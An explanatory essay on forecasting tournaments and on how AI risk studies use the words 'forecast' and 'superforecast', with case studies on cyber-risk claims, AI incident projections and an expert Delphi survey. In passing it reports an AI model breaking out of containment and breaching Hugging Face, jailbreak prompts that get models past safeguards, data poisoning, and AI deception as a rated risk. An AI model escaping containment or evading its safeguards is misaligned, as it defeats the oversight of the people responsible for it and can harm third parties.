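# Forecasting language and forecasting methods in academic AI risk research

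## How forecasting tournaments work

A forecast is a statement of how likely a specified future event is, or of what value a quantity will take by a specified date. Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) call their results forecasts, and a few call them superforecasts. The word "superforecast" comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities on the same questions and the organisers score them once the answers are known. The best-known tournament, which a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015, produced the term "superforecaster" and much of the evidence that some people predict world events reliably better than others.

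An AI risk study is published research that makes a claim, using any method, about how likely some harm from AI is or when it will come. A paper that measures a fault in an existing system without making a claim about the future is not an AI risk study. AI risk studies belong to a wider literature on catastrophe. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard, and the methods they reviewed ranged from opinion polls and philosophical argument to simple mathematical models.

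### From expert judgement to a contest

The tournament grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. In the late 1980s he began asking specialists in politics and economics to estimate the probability of events up to five years away, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models.

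According to *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), the book's experts struggled to outperform specialists from other fields and, on some topics, a plain extrapolation of past rates. This finding is weaker than the claim in popular accounts that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which the paper rejects. The study was also not a contest. Tetlock had promised the wary professionals anonymity, so nobody won or lost in public, and the design gave them no special reason to do their best.

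In a 2011 report, the National Academy of Sciences urged the US intelligence services to track how accurate their analysts' probabilities were. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the services' research agency, responded with a tournament. Five university-based teams received the same questions, and each could recruit forecasters, question them and combine their answers in its own way. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project.

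IARPA's programme drew more than 25,000 forecasters over four years, and they made well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock 2016, *Superforecasting*). It included more than 500 questions (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Far fewer people forecast often enough for anyone to measure their skill with confidence. An analysis of the first two years included only the 743 people who had taken part in both years and made at least 30 predictions (Mellers, Stone and colleagues 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

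The Good Judgment Project won IARPA's forecasting tournament. Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2014 that in the first two years, the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the other teams by 40% and beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%. They also reported that the method was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year, so the comparison with them covers only those two years.

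AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* concludes that "X% better" in Tetlock's usage seems to mean a Brier score X% lower. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so a 60% margin does not mean being right 60% more often. The winning entry was a formula applied to many people's forecasts, and no single forecaster achieved those margins. A correction in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* makes this distinction by replacing the word "superforecasters" with "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method".

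### The life of a question

On 1 September 2011, the tournament opened a question on whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) follow this question from start to finish in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. IARPA chose all the questions, so no team could favour topics that suited its own people. New questions arrived every two weeks, according to one of the project's organisers (World Economic Forum, 2015).

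The organisers had to define in advance what would count as the event happening. For another question, on whether China would see a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, they defined "significant" as at least 20 people infected and five casualties. That question opened on 21 February and was due to close on 30 December, or earlier if such an outbreak occurred.

Forecasters then logged on to a website and entered a probability between 0% and 100%, which they could change at any time until the question closed. On the China Sea question, the best forecasters started at roughly 20%, about how often such clashes had occurred in a four-month period, and lowered the figure as weeks passed without a clash. The project combined the individual probabilities into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

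On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught working illegally in South Korean waters, stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Mellers and her colleagues summarise the criterion as at least one civilian death, and the question resolved as "yes", so the organisers evidently counted the officer as a civilian. The tournament added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for "yes" and for "no", so its scores ran from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, about what a person would have scored by saying 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31, which corresponds to about 19%.

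This does not show that training hurts, because a single question is not enough to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. An event with a true chance of 20% happens one time in five, and a forecaster who says 20% takes a heavy penalty each time it does. The organisers therefore averaged scores over days and over many questions. They recalculated the scores whenever a question closed and posted the leaders' names. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the others in the same experimental group, so forecasters gained by answering questions they knew more about than the others did. Participants who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of their scores.

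Three parts of this procedure can serve as tests of any study presented as forecasting. A resolvable question has a date and criteria specific enough that strangers would agree on the answer. Calibration tracking means recording a forecaster's probabilities and comparing them with outcomes over time, for instance to check whether events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Aggregation means combining several people's estimates into one by a stated rule.

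### Who became a superforecaster

At the end of the first year, the Good Judgment Project put the 60 people with the best scores, five from each of its 12 experimental groups, into five teams of 12. They were about the top 2%, and the project called them superforecasters. It repeated the selection every year.

Forecasting scores alone decided which entrants became superforecasters. A professorship or a reputation for careful thinking did not count. The entrants were not representative of the public, since they needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. In a 2015 analysis by Mellers and colleagues, accuracy correlated at 0.23 with a test of abstract reasoning, at about 0.2 with tests of political knowledge, and at 0.10 with a questionnaire on open-mindedness. These correlations are modest. Many clever, well-informed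 and open-minded people forecast badly, and reasoning like a superforecaster does not show that a person would forecast as accurately as one.

The top 2% of forecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they should have if those forecasters had just been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the main paper on the group, reports high accuracy two years in a row across hundreds of questions. Differences among ordinary participants also lasted. When Mellers and her colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

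Selection changed the superforecasters' circumstances, which makes it harder to say how much of their later success was native skill. They now worked with other strong forecasters and had a flattering title to live up to. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2014 and proposed experiments that would give ordinary forecasters an encouraging label or withhold the label from top ones.

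The evidence for training and teamwork is cleaner because the project randomly assigned people to those conditions. The training took about 45 minutes and taught forecasters to start with how often similar events had happened, average the available estimates from polls, models and experts, and watch for overconfidence. It improved accuracy by about 10%, and the benefit lasted through a season of eight to ten months. Working in teams, or in prediction markets where participants trade on the outcome, added roughly another 10% over working alone. Team members shared news articles and debated each other's reasoning. The project estimated that better recruitment and retention also added about 10%. Its statistical methods for combining forecasts added a further 35% over a plain average.

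### How far ahead the questions looked

Nearly all of this evidence is about the near future. Questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days according to Mellers and colleagues' 2014 paper, or 109 days according to their 2015 paper. The shortest stayed open for two days and the longest for 418. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes the horizons as ranging from a few weeks to several months.

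Even within that span, forecasts were more accurate closer to the outcome. For questions open at least a month in the second year, trained teams averaged 0.40 on the 0-to-2 scale in the first week and 0.16 in the last. Superforecasters went from 0.25 to 0.07. Their first-week forecasts were about as accurate as the last-week forecasts of untrained people working alone, who finished at 0.26. That lead is impressive, but it amounts to months at most. Some of the improvement over time is also unsurprising, since events have often nearly settled a question by its last week.

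For longer periods, the best evidence comes from a 2024 study by Tetlock and his colleagues. Alongside his original research, Tetlock had asked small groups of forecasters, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, about events 5, 10 and 25 years away. Both groups forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The last outcomes became known in 2022. The table gives the average Brier scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, next to a benchmark that assigns every country the overall rate at which such changes turned out to happen.

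| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, forecasters | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear status, benchmark | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, benchmark | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

In both sets of questions, errors grew as forecasters looked further ahead. Part of this growth would occur even if their skill stayed the same. Almost no country changes its nuclear status in five years, so answering "no" to every question scores well, but more changes occur over 25 years. The benchmark helps to separate this effect from loss of skill. At 25 years, the forecasters still beat it comfortably on nuclear status. Their lead on borders had shrunk to almost nothing, though the benchmark had the unfair advantage of hindsight. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other forecasters, but specialists in border disputes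 did not.

Forecasters can therefore have some success decades ahead on some topics, but it is doubtful how far this extends to others. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving topics to give their forecasters a chance, and they attribute the success they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Countries had acquired nuclear weapons before 1988, and borders had moved many times, so forecasters had past rates to start from. They would have no such rates for an unprecedented catastrophe. Beard and colleagues, who recommend wider use of structured methods for consulting experts, likewise describe the intelligence community's forecasting techniques as successful for events "in the near future".

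Old predictions do little to fill the gap. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, draws few lessons from past exercises that looked ten years or more ahead. Its opening, which *How feasible is long range forecasting* reproduces, explains that forecasters often worded their statements too loosely to be judged and rarely put a number on their confidence. Even when the wording was precise, the information needed to check a statement could be hard to find.

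## What the words "forecast" and "superforecast" claim

AI risk researchers make several kinds of statements about the future, and some authors call all of them forecasts. Some researchers give a probability for a definite event. Others work out what would follow from an assumption, describe one way things might go, or report what they personally expect. A forecasting tournament could accept only some of these statements. Each kind can be useful, but readers have to check each in a different way.

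### One subject, four kinds of statement

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. According to Atherton (2026), its editors added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, a rate of about 590 a year. The table gives four invented statements about what might happen to the database in 2028.

| Kind | Example | What would count against it |
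|---|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 30% chance that the editors will add more than 800 incidents during 2028. | The 2028 total, judged together with the same person's other forecasts |
| Projection | If the use of AI doubles between 2026 and 2028, incidents will double with it, and the editors will add about 1,200 during 2028. | A total far from 1,200 in a world where use did double |
| Scenario | In 2028, criminals use cloned voices to empty thousands of bank accounts. Reports flood in, and the editors stop recording minor cases. | A reason why these events could not happen or do not fit together |
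| Personal opinion | AI incidents are getting out of hand, and 2028 will be a terrible year. | Nothing definite, since people can disagree about what makes a year terrible |

A view counts as a forecast, rather than an opinion, if it names an event, a date and a probability. One person's guess of 30% can meet this standard, regardless of how many people agree or how much work went into it. Giving a 10% chance that "AI goes badly wrong" does not, because there is no date and strangers could not agree on whether the event had happened.

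These categories also don't indicate quality. A forecast can be careless, and a scenario can be useful if it prompts a hospital to find a weakness in its emergency plans. Problems arise when a reader mistakes one category for another. Projections are the easiest to mistake for forecasts, because both can give a number for a future year.

### Predictions and projections in climate science

Climate scientists have long faced this confusion, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews their research, has official definitions to prevent it. California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, reproduces one of them in a reference sheet. A climate prediction, or climate forecast, is an attempt to estimate "the actual evolution of the climate in the future", for instance over the next season or decade. It starts from a particular state of the climate and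 is usually probabilistic, since small differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

A climate projection is the simulated response of the climate to an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions. *Climate projection*, a glossary entry from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the IPCC's reason for distinguishing projections from predictions, which is that a projection depends on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized".

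The temperature in 2100 depends heavily on how much coal, oil and gas people burn before then, which a climate model does not predict. Scientists therefore run the model several times, each with a different assumption about emissions, called a scenario. They report each result, called a projection, as an if-then statement. A reader who treats the projection with the highest emissions as a forecast is adding the claim that people will emit that much.

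A projection can become a forecast without any change to the calculation. According to the *prediction* entry in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity body, this happens when someone labels the projection "most likely". The World Bank's climate glossary has almost the same rule. Readers of AI papers can apply this rule by checking whether the authors claim that their assumptions will probably hold.

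A projection can be as useful as a forecast. Officials who can influence the outcome often need to know what would happen under each of their options, which they can't learn from a plain forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review methods for predicting when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance, and they recommend conditional questions instead.

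Climate scientists do not always follow the official definitions of "prediction" and "projection". Bray and von Storch's *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (2009) reports a survey of climate scientists in which about 29% of respondents associated probable developments with projections, and about 20% associated merely possible developments with predictions. Both groups reversed the IPCC's usage. Loterre's *climate projection*, an entry in a French scientific vocabulary, quotes the IPCC's definition but lists "climate scenario" as a synonym. If specialists with an agreed glossary mix up the words, readers in a field without one probably will too.

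Briggs (2014), in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, a conference abstract from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the distinction makes it too easy to excuse a failed model. He thinks scientists should verify scenarios, projections and forecasts alike, and that a modeller whose forecast fails cannot save the model by calling the forecast a projection. He is right about relabelling after the fact, but a projection needs a different test from a forecast because it depends on stated assumptions. If people emit half as much as a projection assumed, the temperature will differ from the projected one even if the model is perfect. A fair check therefore has to establish whether the assumptions came true, or rerun the model with what really happened. Either check requires the assumptions to have been stated precisely.

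### The argument from the label

The complaint about AI risk studies that use the word "forecast" loosely can be set out as an argument:

1. When authors call a result a forecast, they imply that it makes a checkable claim about the future.
2. Readers give the result more credit for this reason than they would give a scenario or an opinion.
3. Some results that authors call forecasts make no checkable claim.
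4. Readers therefore give those results credit that they have not earned.

"Checkable" is an easy standard to meet here. An author would meet it by writing that the AI Incident Database would pass 3,000 entries by the end of 2028, even without giving a probability or a reason. The standard also does not require a tournament, a team or a record of past accuracy.

The claim about readers needs the most evidence, because it concerns how people behave and studying definitions can't settle it. It is plausible. People carry umbrellas because of weather forecasts, and governments plan budgets around growth forecasts, but few would do either because of a story about what might happen. The climate survey complicates the claim, because readers who use the words interchangeably may give a "forecast" no extra credit. They may instead give every statement about the future the credit that only a real forecast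 deserves. They would then be just as badly misled, though the label would not be the only cause.

This conclusion concerns only the credit a study gets from the label. A study with no checkable claim can still earn a reader's trust through good data or a convincing account of how an attack would work. The conclusion also doesn't imply that anyone meant to mislead, since readers can draw the wrong conclusion from the word even when an author uses it innocently.

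### Older and wider meanings of "forecast"

The main objection to the argument is that "forecast" had broad meanings long before anyone ran a tournament. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, specialists answer questions in several rounds. After each round, they see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The journal *Technological Forecasting* began in 1969, more than forty years before IARPA opened its tournament. Technological forecasting included Delphi studies and curves that extended past trends, such as those in the speed of aircraft. On this view, psychologists who study tournaments have no right to reserve an old word for their own method.

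Many people who study AI still use the word this way. In another RAND report, Sarma and colleagues count expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power and scenario analysis as forecasting methods. They advise officials to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools", much as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is.

The objection succeeds against anyone who would refuse to call work a "forecast" unless it has scores or superforecasters. It is much weaker against the demand for a checkable claim, because the older methods usually met that demand. A trend curve gives a value for a date, and a Delphi study typically asks specialists what year they expect something to happen. Scenario analysis is the exception. Even Sarma and colleagues, who use the word "forecast" broadly, list the lack of "resolved forecasts for calibration" among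 the field's weaknesses, so they too want forecasts that somebody can compare with events.

"Superforecasting" has no such history. The Good Judgment Project gave the name only to its most accurate forecasters, and Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, uses "Superforecaster" as a trademark. Readers are likely to know the word as a claim about measured accuracy. Academic authors may use it differently, since the trademark does not bind them and the meanings of words change, but they need to define any other meaning, even if they intend "super-" only for emphasis.

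### "Super-forecasting" the singularity

*Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2022) discusses how AI will change cybersecurity and how defenders might protect themselves against AI systems that act on their own. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which an artificial superintelligence sets off runaway technological growth and transforms civilisation. The journal *Evolving Systems* published the article, by four researchers at British universities, in June 2022 and classed it as a review.

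"Super-forecasting" appears in the title, the keywords and the heading of the results, but the authors never define it. They do not mention superforecasters or tournaments, and none of their 30 references is about either.

They draw on three kinds of material. The first is a short literature review, with a table of five earlier reviews. The second is lists of databases and tools that security analysts could use, such as search engines for internet-connected devices and collections of malicious software. The authors describe these sources but don't analyse data from them, and they name a lack of probabilistic data as one of the main difficulties in measuring cyber risk. The third is Google Trends, which scores the popularity of search terms out of 100. In February 2021 cybersecurity scored 73, AI 61 and cyber risk 3. These scores measure public curiosity, and the authors don't use them in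 any of their forecasts.

The section headed "Super-Forecasts" opens by describing two technologies that already existed, intrusion detection and spam filtering. Fourteen numbered forecasts follow, six about how AI will help defenders, four about how attackers will use it, and four about how and why cybersecurity will fail because of it. One is that attackers will use AI to "poison" defensive systems, which means corrupting the data those systems learn from. Another is that defensive tools from universities fail in practice because researchers train them on old data.

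Most of the fourteen give no date more specific than "near future". Four mention 2021, but their wording differs between versions. One, about AIOps (using AI to run an organisation's computer systems), reads "The rise of AIOps will occur in 2021" in the authors' manuscript. In the published article by Radanliev and colleagues, the rise occurs "from 2021", which sets no deadline. Neither version explains how much adoption would count as a rise.

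The search data suggest that the authors may have started writing when most of 2021 was still ahead. According to the published copy, the journal received Radanliev and colleagues' article on 18 September 2021 and accepted it on 20 February 2022. By then the year was over and the authors could have checked what had happened to AIOps, but the article reports no such check.

None of the fourteen forecasts has a numerical probability, though two include the word "likely". The article gives no scores and no separate estimates from different people, so there were no estimates to combine. For verification, the authors compare their proposed defences with other organisations' frameworks, including one from the chipmaker NVIDIA, but agreement with another framework cannot show that a prediction came true. The article's text does not rely on its two supplementary files for any of the forecasts.

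The list doesn't include the singularity itself. The authors write that its arrival "seems inevitable", citing a 1966 essay by the mathematician I. J. Good, yet they also aim to "mitigate the probability" of it. Nobody can lower the probability of something inevitable, so they may mean that people can limit the damage. Anyone forecasting the singularity would first have to define it. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) concludes that people use the word for several different things, some of them implausible or incoherent.

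The article usefully identifies specific ways in which attackers could gain an advantage. They can ignore data protection law and trade tools with one another, while small companies cannot afford the best defences. A security team could use this as a list of threats. Somebody could also turn parts of it into real forecasts, for example by giving a probability that the European Union's cybersecurity agency would report a criminal poisoning attack on a commercial security product by the end of 2023. As written, the fourteen statements are mostly informed opinions about the direction of change. They do not meet the ordinary standard for a forecast, and nothing in the article supports the prefix "super-".

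### Three courses for AI incidents

The next case is harder to classify because it has dates, numbers and a named data source. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) mainly uses simulations to study how regulators should prioritize reports of AI problems. It begins with a section called "Forecasting future AI incidents", which is meant to show that the volume of reports may become unmanageable.

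They took monthly counts from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covering January 2018 to October 2024. The counts averaged about 20 in 2018, exceeded 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. They extended the series to 2030 with exponential smoothing, a standard technique for continuing a series of numbers.

In its simplest form, exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the current level and updates it each month:

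new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous level

The analyst chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.3, the new level is 30% of the latest count plus 70% of the previous level. The weight on each month's count therefore shrinks by a constant factor every month, and "exponential" refers to these shrinking weights, not to exponential growth in the series. The simplest form predicts the same level for every future month, while other versions also estimate a trend and carry it forward. The authors do not specify their version in the section, but they state that their code is public.

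They present three possible courses:

| Course | What it assumes | Incidents a month by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Unchecked adoption of AI | Possibly more than 2,500 |
| Average case | Regulation slows growth without fully containing it | About 1,000 |
| Best case | Strong regulatory oversight | A decline after 2025, possibly to below current levels |

The assumptions about regulation cannot have come from the smoothing, because monthly counts contain no information about which laws were in force or how well they worked. The authors must have added the effect of regulation themselves, and the section gives no rule for doing so.

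These are projections by the climate scientists' definitions, because each depends on an assumption about regulation, and the authors do not say which assumption will hold or attach a probability to any of the three. "Average case" comes closest to a forecast, but "average" does not mean "most likely". The authors alternate between "forecast", "scenario" and "projection", although two of the three authors work at the Joint Research Centre, whose glossary distinguishes predictions from projections.

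Together, the three courses rule out very little. A monthly count of 300 in 2030 would fit the best case, 1,000 the average case and 2,600 the worst. Each course could still be proved wrong separately, as Briggs would want, if its assumption came true and its number did not. But the authors do not define "strong regulatory oversight", so people in 2030 could disagree about which course the world had followed. The authors also expect incidents involving robustness and digital security to rise most sharply, perhaps to over 1,000 a month, which would match the average case's total for all incidents. They do not specify which course this figure belongs to.

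The section also contains a projection about the past. In June 2023 OpenAI updated ChatGPT in a way that made "jailbreak" prompts, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, harder to use. Cebrian and colleagues plot the later fall in such prompts beside a rising line for what would have happened without the update, and they use the gap to illustrate what regulation can achieve. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the update, so the size of the gap depends on how they extended the earlier trend.

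Counts recorded since 2024 do not show which course is closest. Ground News' *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, a second-hand summary of figures from the OECD's monitor, puts monthly "content incidents" at over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 by January 2026. The early 2024 figure is far below the peak of 844 that Cebrian and his colleagues found for about the same time. This may be because "content incidents" are only a subset of the total, or because the OECD changed its method.

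The result depends on which figures are compared. A level of nearly 500 in 2026 looks like the best case's decline when compared with the paper's own counts. But the newer series roughly doubled in two years, whereas the average case takes about six years to double from its level in late 2023. On that comparison, incidents are growing faster than in the average case. Neither conclusion is reliable unless the two series count the same thing, which remains unclear.

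It is also uncertain how closely either series tracks harm. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is described as an "automated media discourse monitor", so its count can rise because journalists write more about AI. The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which again measures media attention.

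The AI Incident Database added 148 entries in three months, or about 49 a month, which is a tenth of the OECD-based figure for January 2026. Atherton notes that some of them concern older events that the editors had only just reached. To be a forecast, "2,500 incidents a month" would need a named source for the count, a fixed counting method and a stated probability.

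## Questions that can be checked later

To write a resolvable question, one whose answer strangers would agree on, an author has to make five decisions:

1. the event that has to happen
2. the threshold it has to reach, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money
3. the date by which it has to happen
4. the source that will supply the answer
5. the rule for settling disputes, for instance if the source never appears or two sources conflict

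The source and the dispute rule are easy to neglect because they matter only when the date arrives or something close to the event happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, includes an example of such a near miss. One survey question was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. If the question had been whether governments would "crack down" on AI, forecasters could have argued indefinitely about whether the suspension counted.

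Authors can also appoint judges to decide how a question resolves. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list of possible questions for forecasters, relies on a "resolution council" for questions that no other source could answer. The council would give its subjective opinion, so forecasters would have to predict the council's judgment as well as the events themselves.

The institute ran into this difficulty with an earlier survey. It had asked panel members what percentage of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI progress in 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. After a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of their colleagues to choose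 "rapid".

### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim "AI will cause serious cyber harm soon" is too vague for readers to agree on whether it came true. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). One reader could say that this proved the claim right, and another could reply that a break-in at one company is not serious harm. Each version of the claim in the table removes something they could argue about.

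| Version | What strangers could still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI will cause serious cyber harm soon. | What counts as harm, how much is serious, when "soon" ends, and what it means for AI to cause it |
| AI will cause serious cyber harm by the end of 2028. | What is serious, and what AI caused |
| AI will cause more than $50 billion in cybercrime losses in 2028. | Who adds up the losses, and which of them AI caused |
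| The FBI will report more than $50 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2028. | Which figure counts if the FBI revises its total |
| The first total that the FBI publishes for 2028 will exceed $50 billion. If it publishes none by the end of 2029, the question is void. | Very little, unless the FBI changes what it counts |

Losses could plausibly fall above or below the $50 billion threshold. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected $35 billion for 2028 if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly.

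However, the final version no longer mentions AI. Losses could pass $50 billion because of ordinary fraud, or because more victims report it. They could also stay at $30 billion while AI becomes responsible for most of them. This version also measures seriousness by financial loss, so an attack that shuts down a hospital barely counts, and neither does harm that nobody reports to the FBI.

Anyone writing a question about events caused by AI has to define what it means for AI to cause something. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, a question writer asked for help with a draft about events "precipitated by AI" that kill at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion. One person replied with the example of MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software blamed for more than 100 deaths, and asked how much "AI" it involved.

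Existing questions define the cause in different ways. A question on Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, uses the same thresholds but requires an "AI malfunction". According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the rules exclude disasters that a human ordered an AI system to cause or that resulted from human negligence. Deaths caused by a criminal gang using AI to shut down hospitals would therefore not count. In October 2025 Metaculus users gave this question an 80% chance of resolving "yes" before 2032, but that is little evidence of their views on AI-assisted crime.

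The prediction market question *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* depends on whether AI was "the primary cause", meaning legally or morally at fault. Another, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035*, accepts official reports and articles from major news organisations, which makes it easier to resolve, but forecasters are then predicting what officials and journalists will conclude.

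The cyber claim could follow the same pattern and read, "By the end of 2028, a government agency will publish a finding that an AI system was the primary cause of a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion." This version restores AI's role but leaves out attacks that investigators never trace or that governments keep secret. The author must choose which part of the original meaning to give up.

Loose wording sometimes causes no problems. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) concerned attacks before 2025 that use large language models "in some important way". It had 132 forecasters and resolved "no". If there had been a major attack, someone would have had to decide whether the attackers' use of a language model was important.

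### The 272-expert study

In June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals, and the experts rated only those they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

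The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that AI might cause by September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. In later rounds, the experts could revise their answers after seeing the group's ratings and anonymous comments.

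Under business as usual, the average answer for 18 of the 24 risks was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at designing weapons, had the highest average at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more.

Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and do not call them forecasts. They also note that their experts are not forecasters with a track record. They call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, and small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it. But they later argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. Unlike the comparison of risks, that argument depends on the figure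 being roughly right.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary of the project, is less cautious. One of its headings states that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, as though the probability had been measured, but the sentence below attributes the figure to experts.

### What anyone could settle in 2030

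The study gives a date and probabilities, so it is closer to forecasting than the fourteen "super-forecasts" about cybersecurity. Its definition of catastrophe is harder to apply. The scale covers ten areas of harm, and a catastrophe in any of them could count. The table shows five examples.

| Catastrophic outcome | Could strangers agree in 2030? |
|---|---|
| More than 1 million deaths | Yes on the number, if not on the cause |
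| At least $100 billion in financial losses | Only after deciding which losses to add together |
| Several countries without power | Probably, once somebody sets a minimum duration |
| Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | No, without an agreed measure of privacy |
| Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Not on lock-in, which depends on what happens after 2030 |

The financial threshold seems the most precise, but experts appear to have interpreted it differently. One commented that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed "the $20b per year catastrophic economic impact level". The scale has no such level, so the expert had evidently divided the $100 billion threshold by the five years of the study and was adding up many separate attacks. Axios, by contrast, described a catastrophic outcome as "an event" of $100 billion in size.

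At 2025's rate, the losses the FBI alone reports would exceed $100 billion in five years. Not all of that crime involves AI, but an expert who added up losses could reasonably consider catastrophe almost certain, while one who imagined a single $100 billion attack might put the chance at a few percent. The study's average would combine their answers as if both had answered the same question.

Another expert noted that a million software engineers losing $100,000 each in a year of unemployment would also meet the threshold, even if society as a whole became richer. The scale does not specify whether to subtract gains from losses. It also leaves losses between $10 billion and $100 billion unclassified, because the authors raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test but did not raise the upper limit of the level below it.

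Somebody would then have to decide whether AI was responsible, but the study doesn't specify who. One expert gave the example of a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so they miss out on transplants and some die. Whoever decides would have to choose whether to count those deaths in full or compare them with what would have happened under the most likely alternative, such as an expensive blood test that the same patients might never have received.

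A reader raised a similar point in a comment on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study posted on a web forum. The reader asked whether AI had increased these risks or had only become associated with all of them as it spread. Even if everyone agreed that AI had caused a disaster, they would have to choose a category for it. The 24 risks include "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", which are possible causes of a disaster rather than kinds of disaster.

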